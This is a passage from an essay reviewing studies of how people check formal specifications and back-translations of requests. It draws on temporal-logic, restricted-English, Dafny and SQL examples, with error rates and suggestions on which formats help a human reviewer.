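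The drawings suggest why reviewers miss faults. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved a faulty rule were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They seem to have understood the rule well enough to follow it, but they looked for ways to win. One participant instead looked for ways to lose, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

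### Misreading the notation

Some errors come from the notation itself. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of steps. They began the project after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic in a talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the logic, noticed the mistake.

They gave short formulas about coloured lights or a toy locomotive to students who had taken a course on the logic and to 29 researchers who had used it before. When translating formulas into English, two groups of students made errors in 23% and 24% of answers, and the researchers in 15%. When translating English into formulas, both student groups made errors in 47% of answers, and the researchers in 28%. This is some reason to let a model write the formula and have a person read it, although 15%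 is a high error rate for experts reading one line.

Two formulas caused particular trouble:

| Formula | What it means | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| `Red U Green` | Red stays on until green comes on, and green does come on | Green may never come on |
| `Red => X(X(X(Red)))` | If red is on at the first step, it is on three steps later | The rule applies at every step |

People expect a rule stated in ordinary English to keep applying, but in this logic it applies only at the first step unless the formula includes "always".

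A lecture by Prasad, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, contains a subtler example. These formulas both look like translations of "the blue light turns on exactly once":

```
(not Blue) U (Blue and X(G(not Blue)))
F(Blue and X(G(not Blue)))
```

`X` means "at the next step". The first formula is correct. The second requires only that there be a last time the light is on. A light that is on at steps 1 and 3 and off at every other step satisfies the second formula but not the first. Someone who couldn't read either formula could still say that this light did not come on exactly once.

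People can also misstate what they want in the first place. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) reports that people often misdescribed how they wanted objects arranged when they used a formal language, even one that translates directly into English. When they used ordinary language, they often left things out.

### Formal rules that look like English

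Another approach is to write the rules in restricted English, where each sentence pattern has an exact meaning. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested one such language on 36 people, mostly computer scientists and engineers. For each question, participants saw a sentence and a diagram of a system's behaviour, and judged whether the behaviour satisfied the sentence.

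People with no training in the language got 75% right, and those with some training got 79%. The survey deliberately included many edge cases, so accuracy on everyday rules is probably higher. Some phrases misled most readers or split them almost evenly:

| Phrase | Exact meaning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "once R becomes satisfied" | R must change from false to true, so being true at the start doesn't count | 11–17% |
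| "R holds after at most 1 second" | R must hold from then on | 53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S may also hold when R does not | 64% |

Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score of 11–17% means that most people shared a different reading. They seem to have assumed, sensibly, that R was false before the diagram began. The language's designers arguably chose the wrong words.

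Suppose the accounts department approves the rule "once a payment becomes late, the customer gets a reminder within seven days". Taken literally, the rule means that a customer whose payment was already late when the system started would never get a reminder. An employee could read the rule carefully, agree with it and still approve something they didn't want.

Experience with formal logic correlated strongly with higher scores (0.65), but experience in writing requirements had no clear effect. Henkel and colleagues plan to fix some phrases by adding words such as "immediately" and "persistently".

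### How a fluent back-translation hides an error

A back-translation is easier to read than a formula, but it can repeat the request without revealing how the system interpreted it. In the compiled payments program, the filtered rows are stored in a variable called `late`, and the email template is called `late_payment_reminder`. A model describing that program might write:

> Emails customers whose November payment was late.

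This matches the request word for word, so the employee would probably approve it. It doesn't mention that "late" refers to the date the money arrived, or that the program skips customers who haven't paid. A more useful description would be:

> Emails customers whose bill was due in November and whose money arrived after the due date. Skips anyone with no arrival date.

As with the refund rule, the risk is greater if the model has seen the request. *claimcheck* tests this with two models. One describes the formal statement without seeing the request, and the other compares that description with the request. In one example, a function should remove the first item of a list, but its specification amounts to this:

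```dafny
method RemoveFirst(items: array<int>) returns (result: array<int>)
requires items.Length > 0
ensures result[..] == items[..items.Length - 1]
```

The last line keeps everything except the *last* item. The first model described this correctly despite the function's name, and the second model detected the conflict. When the researchers gave the first model the requests, the share of faulty statements that the system caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the formal language.

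The judges in that experiment were models, so it doesn't show how well people would do. Users already know their own request, so someone who reads "late" will probably supply the meaning they had in mind. Back-translation is not always the best method for models either. The strongest judge tested did about as well with a single prompt containing both texts and a list of what to look for. *claimcheck* also cites an earlier comparison on Lean statements, where a judge that saw both texts did better than one that used back-translation.

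### Do written explanations help?

In a classroom study, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025, *Augmenting, Not Replacing*) taught students temporal logic, had them interpret formulas with and without explanations written by a language model, and then used the results to improve the prompt that generates the explanations. Kung, Punuru and colleagues (2026, *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL*) continued this work by studying how students use such explanations while translating formulas into English. Both studies concern understanding a formula, but a reviewer also has to notice when an accurate explanation describes something they didn't want.

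The figures for database queries are clearer. In *BenchPress* (October 2025), Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues had 18 people write English descriptions of 30 SQL queries. One group worked by hand, a second could use an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the BenchPress tool, which suggests four descriptions based on the database's structure and similar queries from earlier in the session. People can edit the suggestions or add what they know about the organisation.

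| | By hand | Ordinary chatbot | BenchPress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all queries | 73.9% | 83.1% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy on company-style queries | 60.1% | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Total time in minutes | 184 | 32 | 28 |

The chatbot saved a lot of time but improved accuracy on the company-style queries by only six points. BenchPress did much better on those queries, probably because it supplied context that the queries lack. For example, one university database has a table called `ACADEMIC_TERMS` for the current period and another called `ACADEMIC_TERMS_ALL` that includes past terms. The description "Lists the academic terms" seems to fit a query on either table, but it doesn't show whether past terms are included.

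Each group had about six people, so the exact differences between groups are uncertain. Participants had to describe a query accurately but didn't have to decide whether it was the query they had wanted. BenchPress may help produce better back-translations, but the study doesn't show that people would catch more mistakes by reading them.

### What to show a reviewer

The payments request shows how much the choice of format can matter:

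| Format | What the employee would see | What the employee could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | `arrived > due` | That an empty arrival date counts as false |
| Back-translation | "Payments that arrived after the due date" | Anything the description leaves out |
| Example | "Ali paid on the 9th and the money arrived on the 12th. He gets a reminder." | Any problem the example doesn't involve |
| Simulation | The two emails that the program would send | Dina, who gets no email |

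The best evidence is for examples, which made programmers in the TiCoder study about twice as accurate at judging code. An example covers one situation, so the user doesn't have to imagine every situation a rule allows. But someone has to choose the right example, and Hurley and colleagues' participants mostly had to find their own.

Software can help by looking for cases where two possible formulas disagree, like the blue light that comes on twice. ARTEMIS, a system by Mendoza et al. (2026), has a model rewrite each requirement in structured English and then translate it into logic. The system then shows users short sequences of events to accept or reject. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest showing a rule alongside examples of what it allows. They also suggest asking people which of several rules is right, because showing only one encourages them to say yes.

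A simulation on real data is easy to understand but covers only the customers in today's file. It could also group the dropped rows by reason to reveal cases like Dina's, since a line like "skipped because there is no arrival date: 212 customers" is hard to overlook.

For this request, it would be sensible to combine a back-translation that spells out what "late" means with the examples of Ali and Dina. None of the experiments above tested that combination.

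### Expert review of one statement and routine approval of many

Reviewers did well with the Riemann hypothesis, where experts had a few lines to check and agreed in advance on what those lines should mean. Careful review can also work on less famous material. For *AuXSpec* (2026), people checked 300 reference problems against a fixed list of questions and found confirmed errors in 21. But experts still miss things, such as the weak Dafny specifications that reviewers had labelled "strong". In *AuXSpec*, review and attempted proofs overlapped on only three of the 14 problems with specification errors, so neither could replace the other.

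By contrast, an employee who approves dozens of plans a day may have a minute for each, and has little reason to expect a mistake because most plans are fine. None of these experiments followed people through months of such work. The closest evidence is that eight of Hurley and colleagues' 51 participants gave up within a single session, even though each correct answer earned them $2.

A weak reviewer removes fewer errors than one might expect. Let w be the share of plans that are wrong, d the share of wrong plans that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good plans that the reviewer rejects. The share of approved plans that are wrong is then

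w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

Suppose 10% of plans are wrong, and a human reviewer rejects 40% of the wrong plans and 10% of the good ones. About 7% of the plans the reviewer approves will still be wrong.

Models could reduce the number of plans people have to read. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) compared models' judgements with the majority view of three people, and concluded that models can pick out likely errors for human review but shouldn't make the final decision. If 10 of 100 plans were wrong, and a model flagged 90% of those and 20% of the good ones, the employee would read 27 plans, nine of them wrong, and would have almost four times as long for each. Hurley and colleagues' results suggest that extra time alone may not help much, so the system should also point out the suspected error in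 each plan it flags.

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid routine human review, which they call costly. But they also found that choosing a model's most common answer can select a mistake. On one task, the most common of 30 generated specifications was wrong. It appeared eight times, while the correct one appeared five times.

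One system builds two artificial languages for each task, designed so that the model can't copy the structure of its answer from one to the other. It accepts a specification only if a solver proves that its versions in the two languages are equivalent. Compared with the best of three simpler methods, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12% on one benchmark and 43% on another. The check can still miss an error if both versions misread the request in the same way. When the versions disagree, the request may be ambiguous, and a person can then settle a specific question.

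If an organisation fixes definitions such as "late" in advance, its experts can take their time reviewing each one, using cases like Ali's and Dina's. Employees then have less to judge in each plan.
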